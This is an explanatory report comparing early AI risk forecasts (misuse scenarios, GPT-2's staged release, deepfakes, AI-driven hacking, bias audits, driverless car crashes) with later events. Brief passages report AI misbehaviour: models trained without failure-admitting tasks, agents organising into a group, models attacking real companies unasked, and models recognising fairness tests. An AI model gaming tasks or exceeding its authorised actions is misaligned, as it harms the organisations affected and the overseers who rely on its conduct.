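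*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the 2016 paper's five problems with real cases to find what such technical frameworks miss. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a 2022 list that added monitoring and the safety of the wider setting in which people use a system. Those additions would have been useful in 2026, when a supplier's mistakes exposed several developers at once. The 2016 paper also did not predict that agents with separate tasks would organise themselves into a group, as OpenAI's did.

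Nine years before McKinsey added the risk of unauthorised action by AI systems to its survey, Amodei and colleagues had described several ways it could happen.

Early warning did not prevent these faults, even at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the first author of the list. While training Mythos 5, the company had early versions of tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it could not legitimately finish. It trained one version of the model with these tasks and one without. Staff worried that the tasks might make the model lazy, and found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that one, a decision it now considers a mistake.

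## Misuse scenarios and the attacks that followed

While Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, other specialists of the period asked how criminals, terrorists and governments might deliberately misuse AI. They had hardly any cases to study, so they wrote scenarios. They took a tool that existed or soon would, imagined somebody with a reason to abuse it, and worked out what that person could do and who might be able to stop it.

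### Three ways AI could change attacks

The best-known scenarios grew out of a workshop at the University of Oxford in February 2017. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) considered only technology that had at least been demonstrated or seemed plausible within five years, and left out accidents and indirect threats such as mass unemployment. Its 26 authors included academics, security researchers and OpenAI staff.

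"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) forecast that AI would change attacks in three ways. It would expand existing threats by making attacks cheaper, so more people could carry them out, more often and against more targets. It would introduce new threats, such as imitating a particular person's voice, which few people can do unaided. It would also make the typical attack more effective, more precisely aimed and harder to trace.

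Their main example was phishing, in which a criminal sends messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. A criminal can send one crude email to a million people and profit from the few who respond. A message written for one person that seems to come from a colleague works much better, but somebody has to research the victim and write it. If software does that work, the personal message costs little more than the crude one, and ordinary employees become worth targeting.

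Brundage and colleagues grouped their scenarios under digital, physical and political security, and wrote some of them as short stories. In one, an office manager opens a brochure for model trains that contains malicious software. Criminals sent it to her because an AI system had worked out from her online profile what she would click on. In another, a gang uses AI to find software flaws and holds tens of millions of people's phones and laptops to ransom. In a third, a cleaning robot with a bomb inside joins a ministry's own robots, recognises the finance minister and explodes. In another, police arrest a man who has ordered smoke bombs for a protest, because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him. Shorter scenarios covered fake videos of state leaders and personalised disinformation for voters in swing districts.

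Brundage and colleagues warned that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts. Some might turn out to be impossible, and others might be possible but never happen. Although this warning was honest, it means that events can confirm a scenario but can't really prove it wrong.

### A ranking of AI crimes

University College London (UCL) tried to rank such crimes by seriousness. In February 2019 it brought together 31 people for two days: 14 academics, 10 people from government, the police and defence, and 7 from companies. They worked in small groups and rated each crime for the harm it would do, the criminal's profit, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to defeat.

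For each of these four qualities, a group arranged sticky notes on a grid with one space at either end and four in the middle column. This made people pick out the extreme cases and saved them from arguing over the average ones. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' scores, put the four qualities on a common scale and combined them:

*severity = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit)*

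The first sum represents the chance that the crime succeeds, and the second represents how bad the result would be. The formula takes the lower of the two, so a crime ranked high only if it was both likely to work and damaging. A small robot that climbs through a cat flap to steal keys, for example, seemed fairly achievable but ranked low because it could do little harm.

UCL's *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020) announced a ranking of AI crime threats with fake audio and video at the top. The other crimes in the highest group were driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and fake news written by AI. The final ranking had 18 categories, although the press release mentions 20.

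The grid showed only which crimes the participants thought worse than others, so some note had to go in the last column even if every crime on the table was trivial. The participants also tended to rank crimes lower if they targeted one person at a time. AI-assisted stalking finished in the lowest group, and the organisers explained that this was because they saw no way to do it on a large scale, not because it did little damage to victims.

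During the workshop, news broke that OpenAI was withholding the full version of GPT-2. The organisers thought this supported the view that AI could write fake news.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned of misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI released a version 8 percent the size of the full model. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped that withholding it would give people time to discuss the consequences. It said it was not sure the decision was right.

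The decision was directly linked to the Oxford scenarios. According to Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Brundage had since joined OpenAI and was heavily involved in the decision. The 2018 report had raised the question of whether researchers should sometimes delay publication for security reasons, and OpenAI tried doing so.

Many language researchers disliked the result. Anima Anandkumar told OpenAI that it was doing the "opposite of open" and spreading fear while making it harder for others to check the work. Mark Riedl said withholding the model made it look more impressive and let OpenAI talk about saving the world. Packt Hub collected both comments from Twitter.

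Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, took the argument about security more seriously. He estimated that another organisation could train a copy for about $100,000, including trial and error, and would probably need at least a couple of months. The delay would give people time to prepare, just as security researchers give a software company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. But a foreign government that wanted to swing an election could easily afford $100,000, while the small organisations that might help detect its propaganda could not. Howard didn't know which consideration mattered more.

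In May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and checking for abuse between releases. It published a version about a quarter of the full size that month and a half-size one in August. By then several people had made copies. One of them, Vanya Cohen, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the delay hindered defences more than it hindered copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for recognising their own text. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little in this case but might be a useful precedent.

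OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, nine months after announcing it, and reported its own and its partners' findings. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version and 6.07 for the quarter-size one. A centre at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. However, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing.

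OpenAI had also built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. If it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing, for example, and 100 out of 10,000 posts came from a machine, it would catch 95 of those but also flag 495 posts by people. About five out of six flagged posts would then be human writing.

Holding back the full GPT-2 probably does not explain the absence of known abuse, because the half-size version had been public since August and readers found it almost as convincing. A better explanation is that GPT-2 saved a propagandist little work. Even on familiar topics, only about half of its passages were reasonable, so somebody had to read them all and throw many away. OpenAI also admitted that it could not be aware of every threat, and it had been watching for less than a year.

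### Sexual deepfakes

*The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) reported that the detection company Deeptrace had found 14,678 deepfake videos online in the summer of 2019, nearly twice as many as seven months earlier. Of these, 96 percent were pornographic, and the four largest deepfake pornography sites had more than 134 million views. Much of the media attention at the time was on elections and cyberattacks.

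The 96 percent is a share of the deepfakes that Deeptrace could find. It searched several video sites for the word "deepfake", looked at specialised YouTube channels and counted everything on the dedicated pornography sites. Somebody who wants to deceive voters would not put "deepfake" in the title, so this method would miss the videos that worried political commentators, as well as anything shared privately. Even so, these omissions cannot easily explain the gap between 14,056 pornographic videos and about 600 others.

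All the subjects Deeptrace could identify in the pornographic videos were women, and 99 percent worked in entertainment. The figure for entertainers is less reliable because Deeptrace took names from the video titles and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database of notable people, where it would rarely have found a student or a colleague.

Private individuals were at risk. An app called DeepNude, launched in June 2019, turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds, but did not work on men. Its creators took it down within days, after a critical article brought more visitors than their servers could handle. Other people kept distributing copies, and two new services charged as little as $1 a photo.

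Brundage and colleagues gave sexual deepfakes a single paragraph, mainly as an early sign that people might stop trusting video. They noted that the first ones appeared on forums that clearly labelled them as fictitious, which kept viewers from being deceived but did little for the women shown. None of UCL's 18 categories was about sexual images, though fake video ranked highest. Participants had fraud and politics in mind, and were looking for crimes that could hurt many people at once. Deepfake pornography also came to hurt many people, but it targeted them individually. In 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish such images without the person's consent.

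### Fraud with copied voices and faces

Participants in UCL's workshop imagined criminals who call elderly parents while posing as their children, or who talk their way into secure systems. A case of this kind may have happened within weeks. In March 2019 the head of a British energy company sent $243,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary after a phone call from a man who sounded like his German boss. The company's insurer blamed synthetic audio, but Ajder and colleagues point out that nobody published a recording or any other proof, so the caller could have been a good mimic.

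In early 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering company Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated copies of coworkers. Brundage and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that chatbots might one day "masquerade visually as another person in a video chat".

Phishing is much harder to assess, since a well-written email doesn't show who or what wrote it. Brundage and colleagues noted this problem in 2018, when they found no publicly documented attack that used AI.

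### Elections

Deeptrace's two main political cases from 2018 and 2019 were about real or probably real videos. Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had been out of public view for months when his government released a video of his New Year's address. He looked odd in it, and opponents called it a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as evidence that something was wrong with the president. Later forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation. The government said that Bongo had had a stroke. In Malaysia, a minister and his supporters dismissed a sex tape as a deepfake, but foreign experts found no sign that it was one.

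Brundage and colleagues had also foreseen that good forgeries would make it easier to deny genuine evidence. Such a denial doesn't require AI if the audience has heard of deepfakes. Crude editing could also deceive people in the way they feared AI would. In May 2019 somebody slowed down a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi so that she seemed drunk, and the video got over 2.2 million views on one Facebook page within 48 hours.

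AI-made political content is now common. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), citing Poynter, puts spending for the 2026 US midterms at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level. That would make the 2024 figure about $60,000, so some of the increase may come from better identification of AI ads. Campaigns often used AI in place of stock footage, but some made deepfakes, including one of a speech that a Texas Senate candidate never gave. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that by 11 October researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70 percent of them did not disclose it.

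Spending doesn't show how many voters believed the advertisements or changed their minds. The available evidence suggests that deliberate deception has had smaller effects than many people feared. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found that only a fraction of political deepfakes were deceptive. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its models, and that none seemed to have gained a much larger audience as a result. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, and it can't see what people do with other companies' models. A single deceptive video could also do a lot of damage if it appeared the night before a close vote, but nobody has shown that a deepfake decided a national election.

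### Hacking with AI agents

The best automated hacking system of 2016 won a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA but did poorly against human experts. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless expected such systems to improve rapidly. For several years after 2018, AI-assisted hacking was mostly limited to demonstrations.

On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. AI had become so good at finding flaws that software companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attackers exploiting flaws.

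Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, with incidents at organisations in several sectors. The attackers used agents that run hacking tools, with software that security professionals had designed to test their own defences. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave attackers no ability they could not have got elsewhere. The agents made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC did not say how many attacks there were, so the size of the rise is unclear.

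This is very close to what Brundage and colleagues meant by the expansion of existing threats. Their general argument about cost has held up better than most of their specific scenarios, perhaps because it assumed only that attackers would use cheap labour if they could get it. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly concludes that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase the speed and scale of their attacks. Brundage and colleagues also pointed out that attackers and defenders can both use a program that looks for flaws.

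The newest models can do more than the attacks in the NCSC's warning required. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. Both Astra models did original security research during the attacks, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

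The tests were easier than a real attack in some respects. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. They are evidence of what a criminal could do with such a model and no safeguards, while the NCSC's warning is evidence of what criminals were already doing, often with cheap open models. An organisation that plans its defences from past attacks alone will probably underestimate the next ones. (The models that broke into real companies during tests are a separate problem, because nobody had told them to attack those companies.)

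### Verdicts on the scenarios

| Scenario | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automated phishing and impersonation | Named and occurred | Fraud by fake video call, as at Arup |
| Automated hacking | Named but smaller or later than expected | The NCSC saw a marked rise only in autumn 2026 |
| Attacks on AI systems | Named but arrived by another route | Prompt injection became the main worry, not altered images |
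| Killings with robots, drone swarms or hijacked cars | Named but smaller or later than expected | Few if any known attacks by autonomous machines outside war |
| State surveillance of dissent | Named and occurred | Police in Xinjiang, China, used software to flag people for detention |
| Fake video or text that sways elections | Named but smaller or later than expected | Much AI content, little sign of changed results |
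| Real recordings dismissed as fake | Named and occurred | The coup attempt in Gabon |
| Sexual deepfakes | Barely named | One paragraph in 2018 and no category in UCL's ranking |

The surveillance scenario deserves less credit than its verdict suggests, because the system in Xinjiang was already running when the 2018 report came out. Sexual deepfakes were also visible by then, so the report left them out more through inattention than through lack of foresight.

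Whether the forecasts about hacking were right depends on what "expected" means. Brundage and colleagues gave no date, but they thought attacks using machine learning were likely "soon", if they were not already happening. They also cited a 2017 survey in which 62 percent of people at Black Hat, a security conference, expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Some attackers may have done so without anyone noticing. The rise that the NCSC reported came nine years after the survey. A company that had seen no such attacks in the first five years might reasonably have taken hacking off its list of AI risks, but that would have been a mistake.

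Scenarios cannot prevent that mistake, because they describe how an attack would work, not how often or when it will happen. A bomb in a cleaning robot and a fake voice on the telephone were equally plausible as scenarios. To choose between them, a security manager would have needed to know how many attacks were attempted and roughly how many succeeded. Gartner's prediction about false information had also been impossible to check for lack of figures.

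Deeptrace's count shows that even a rough survey can correct expectations about misuse. It took two months, relied largely on keyword searches and missed a great deal, but it showed readers in September 2019 that most of the people deepfakes were already hurting were women and hardly any were politicians.

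## Bias: audits, lawsuits and the effect of early warnings

Algorithmic bias is one of the best-documented AI risks of the period because anyone with access to a scoring system can test it for bias, and researchers and journalists did so several times between 2016 and 2019. There is much less evidence on how many people biased systems harmed, or on whether early warnings kept that number down.

### How an audit works

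An auditor can feed a system cases that differ only in one respect, such as the applicant's name, and see whether the results differ. Economists tested employers this way long before anybody tested software. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés with typically White names drew 50 percent more callbacks from employers in Boston and Chicago than those with typically Black names.

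An auditor can also compare a system's past answers with the correct ones and calculate an error rate for each group. This takes more data, including people's race or sex, which companies often don't record. But it can reveal faults that tests with matched names would miss, because a scoring system that doesn't use names can still treat groups differently based on other data, such as medical bills.

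### COMPAS and the fairness trade-off

In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica tested COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It used Florida's open-records laws to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County. Its reporters kept only the people scored before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and checked who faced a new charge within two years.

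ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives error rates for 7,214 defendants. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of White defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48 percent of White defendants and 28 percent of Black defendants as low risk.

Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, disputed the analysis, arguing that a medium or high score meant nearly the same thing for both groups. Among defendants with such a score, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of White defendants reoffended. These figures and the unequal error rates come from the same data, and both are correct.

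For example, suppose a score has two levels and is equally well calibrated for two groups, so that in each group 60 percent of people with a high score reoffend and 20 percent of people with a low score do. Suppose also that 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend and 40 of 100 in group B, which is close to the actual rates for Black and White defendants in Broward County. Then 75 people in group A must have a high score, but only 50 in group B.

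| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, reoffend | 45 | 30 |
| High score, don't reoffend | 30 | 20 |
| Low score, reoffend | 5 | 10 |
| Low score, don't reoffend | 20 | 40 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high score | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Reoffenders with a low score | 5 of 50 (10%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general rule in 2017:

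*FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)*

Here *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, and *PPV* is the share of people with a high score who reoffend. *FPR* is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high score, and *FNR* is the share of reoffenders who get a low score. If two groups have the same *PPV* but different *p*, they cannot have both the same *FPR* and the same *FNR*, unless everyone with a high score reoffends.

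A court could equalise the false alarms by setting a higher cut-off for group A, but it would then detain one defendant and release another with the same score because they belonged to different groups. That would be hard to defend under American law.

The arithmetic doesn't settle whether COMPAS was fair. A new charge is also an imperfect measure of a new crime. If the police charge Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score that is well calibrated for charges exaggerates Black people's risk of offending. COMPAS was also not very accurate for anyone. Given two random defendants, it ranked their risk correctly about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

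### Faces, résumés and hospital patients

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. In two existing collections of test photographs, about 80 and 86 percent of the people had lighter skin, so a product could do badly on darker faces and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries.

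Products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii misclassified the gender of up to 34.7 percent of the darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men. Random guessing between the two possible answers would be wrong half the time, so the worst product was only somewhat better than chance for darker-skinned women. The photographs were easy to classify, with steady lighting and people facing the camera.

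Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool that gave job applicants between one and five stars. Engineers had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. It learned to mark down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". The engineers corrected both faults but couldn't be sure that the tool wouldn't discriminate in other ways. This is the least certain of the early cases, because the account came from five unnamed people and Amazon published no error rates.

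In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial score that helped an American hospital choose patients for extra care. The score used predicted medical costs to estimate medical need. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, the score underestimated how much care Black patients needed. At the score where patients automatically qualified for extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those who qualified from 18 to 47 percent.

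The score predicted costs, its intended target, about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked only those predictions would have passed it. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried predicting a combination of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84 percent.

Bias in scoring systems is clearly a risk that writers named and that occurred, although by 2019 a consultant who warned of it was partly describing cases already in the news.

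### Language models as recruiters and advisers

An employer can use a language model to screen résumés, much as Amazon's tool did, so auditors could reuse the test with matched names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, and the model had to answer yes or no on whether to offer a telephone interview.

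OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap economists had measured in a field experiment with large American companies. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, though two of those results were weak enough to be due to chance. Most of the later models also favoured women.

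Gao and colleagues suggest that developers trained the old bias out of their models, overcorrected, and have since moved towards neutrality. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test the cause, and only one model represents the period before the change.

The results also depend on how the auditor asks. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. The advantage candidates gained from being at the top of a list was about as large as any racial difference in the rankings.

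When four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89 percent of cases. They also gave equal ranks to candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the equal ranking doesn't show that they were hiding a preference. But an employer who checks a model by swapping names on one résumé may learn little about how it will rank real applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran took their ranking results from a disguised version of the test, in which the candidates also differed in quality, and they warn against treating the absence of a gap as proof of fairness.

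*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports much larger differences in six models that anyone can download. The researchers varied the wording of the job advertisement and stated the candidate's sex or race outright. Assertive wording lowered the ratings of women, and wording that hinted at exclusion lowered those of non-White candidates. The explicit labels caused most of the effect, which may be one reason audits that rely on names find smaller differences.

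Advice is harder to audit than a yes-or-no decision. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova et al., 2025) tested five models by asking what salary a person should request in a negotiation, changing only the description of the person. In one case, OpenAI's o3 advised a male medical specialist in Denver to ask for $400,000 and an equally qualified woman to ask for $280,000. Peter Asaro had warned that software trained on past salaries would offer women less. Here, a woman who followed the software's advice would ask for less before any employer had made an offer.

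Language models can absorb old patterns from their training data, as scoring models did, and auditors can still find these patterns by comparing matched cases. But often there is no longer a right answer to check the output against. ProPublica could look up whether a defendant had faced a new charge, but no record shows what salary a chatbot should have recommended. Bias is also harder to fix in a language model. Obermeyer and colleagues could replace cost with a better target, but a language model's advice on pay does not come from a single target that a developer could replace.

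An audit also goes out of date when the developer replaces the model. An employer who had added points to Black applicants' scores to offset GPT-3.5-turbo's bias would have added to the opposite bias after switching to GPT-4o-mini, which already favoured Black applicants. Early writers mostly expected AI to repeat existing prejudice, so *named but arrived by another route* is the better verdict for language models used in hiring.

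### The case against Workday

In the best-known American lawsuit over AI in hiring, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 over its software for scoring applicants. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring tools, and that all of them had rejected him. Some rejections came within hours, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications.

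The court rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let Mobley argue disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice hurts one group more than others. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court also accepted that Workday could count as an "agent" of the employers, because they had plausibly given it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Software suppliers therefore can't assume that only their customers are liable.

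In May 2025 the court allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the legal bar for this step is low. More than 15,000 people have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring class actions that could cover millions of applicants.

Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

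The comparison between employers is weak evidence, because most applicants everywhere are rejected or hear nothing. According to the plaintiffs' figures, employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, fewer than 8 for every 100 applications. A useful comparison would show whether the gap between older and younger applicants was wider at employers that used the feature. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

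### Official findings on government scores

Public authorities have reached firmer conclusions about some of the scoring systems that governments use. The Dutch tax authority used a model to select childcare benefit claims for closer checks, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority found this discriminatory. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

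The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 because officials had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments. The model was only part of the cause. Harsh rules made small mistakes ruinous, and officials made many of the worst decisions themselves.

In February 2024, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions internally assessed a model that flags possible fraud in requests for advance benefit payments. The assessment, which the Guardian reported that December, found differences in whom the model wrongly selected for investigation, including by age, disability and nationality. The department had not yet tested the model for bias by race or sex. It said that staff always made the final decision. That limits the harm, but some groups still face more investigations.

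### Whether early warnings reduced the harm

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that discriminatory AI has done less harm than a reader of the research would have feared, largely because scholars exposed the danger early, proposed remedies and opposed the worst systems. If he is right, the warnings about bias partly prevented the harm they predicted. But Lazar gives no figure for the harm, and the early writers gave none for what they expected. Gartner made a forecast about erroneous AI projects but did not estimate how many people would suffer.

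The best evidence for Lazar's view comes from *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), a follow-up to Gender Shades that retested the three companies' products. All three had released new versions within seven months, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. *Actionable Auditing* also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and these misclassified 31 and 23 percent of darker-skinned women. General technical progress would presumably have helped Amazon and Kairos too, so the public criticism probably caused much of the improvement.

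Still, a lower error rate in a test does not necessarily mean less harm. The companies knew what kind of photographs the auditors had used, and nobody had counted how many people the earlier errors had hurt.

Amazon's hiring tool fits Lazar's account less well. Amazon's engineers noticed the bias in 2015, before the COMPAS and Gender Shades audits, so the company's own checks seem to deserve the credit for finding it. Most companies also did not respond to the warnings, since McKinsey's respondents ranked fairness low and few were working on it.

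Slow adoption is a simpler explanation, because many companies used little AI before 2020 and so had few biased systems that could do harm, but it can't account for fields in which scores were already common. Obermeyer and colleagues cited an industry estimate that health scores like the one they studied affected about 200 million Americans a year.

Existing law also gave companies a reason to be careful, whether or not they had read any research on AI. Mobley's claims rest on statutes from 1964, 1967 and 1990, whose reach is now disputed. Workday argues that the 1967 age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact and, HR Dive reports, cites two federal appeals courts in support. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), a federal memo of June 2026 went further and argued that enforcing disparate-impact rules conflicts with the 1964 statute. Connecticut,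 by contrast, has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

Or the harm may be large but unseen. A rejected applicant rarely learns that software scored the application, let alone how it scored other people. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits from 18. Some of the others may have had no such tool or decided that the law did not cover theirs.

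The city has not checked companies very thoroughly. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while state auditors who examined the same companies found at least 17.

The people harmed include the Dutch parents, the hospital patients and Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. These cases show that the danger was real, but not whether the total harm was smaller than people had feared. Lazar's argument holds for particular products that researchers criticised by name, but for discriminatory AI as a whole, the evidence doesn't yet support it over the alternatives, several of which could be true at once.

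Different evidence would support each explanation:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Early warnings worked | Products that researchers criticised improve more than similar ones they ignored, and company records give the criticism as the reason |
| Adoption was slow | The share of decisions that are biased stays the same, while their number rises with use |
| Existing law deterred companies | Otherwise similar systems are fairer where victims can sue than where they cannot |
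| Nobody measures the harm | Audits of randomly chosen systems find far more bias than complaints and lawsuits reveal |
| The harm occurred after all | A count of people wrongly rejected, investigated or arrested matches a forecast from the time |

Nobody can run the last test, because the early writers made no such forecast. Most of the other tests require records that link each decision to the person's age, race or sex. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault in the health score because the hospital's records included race. The Workday plaintiffs are trying to prove age discrimination with data that, according to the company, contain no ages.

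## Self-driving cars and connected devices: crash and attack records

Crashes and network attacks are easier to count than biased decisions. In the United States, companies that run driverless cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Companies that carry internet traffic measure the attacks on their networks. The crash records support an old worry about inattentive drivers much more than the famous worry about how a car should choose whom to hit. Attacks through connected devices happened as predicted, but AI had very little to do with them.

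### Whom a car should hit

In the Swansea paper, Jak Spencer asked whether a driverless car should hit an 80-year-old or a 3-year-old. Many ethicists were asking similar questions, and the largest study of such questions was the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories.

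Each visitor saw 13 accidents in which a car could not avoid killing somebody. In one, the brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor clicked on the outcome he or she preferred. The site varied nine factors:

- people or pets
- more lives or fewer
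- young or old
- male or female
- fit or unfit
- high or low social status
- crossing legally or illegally
- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving

Because the site varied these factors independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered.

The strongest preferences were for saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. This preference was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. It also conflicted with a 2017 proposal by a German ethics commission that cars should never distinguish between people by age. The visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries.

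The experiment studied moral opinion and could not show how often such choices arise. Visitors knew exactly who was on the road and who would die, a certainty that Awad and colleagues called "technologically unrealistic". They argued that society should agree on the rules in advance, however rare the cases. *Machine Ethics* repeats the common objection that engineers should be working out how to avoid killing anyone instead of whom to kill.

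*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defended the use of trolley problems. It also noted that some writers had in mind dilemmas that arise in normal driving, such as how heavily to brake. A decision of roughly this kind had contributed to a death in 2018.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat, but Uber's software was driving, at about 45 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

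| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her by radar, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Treated her as stationary after each change, otherwise as traffic in the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as traffic in the next lane |
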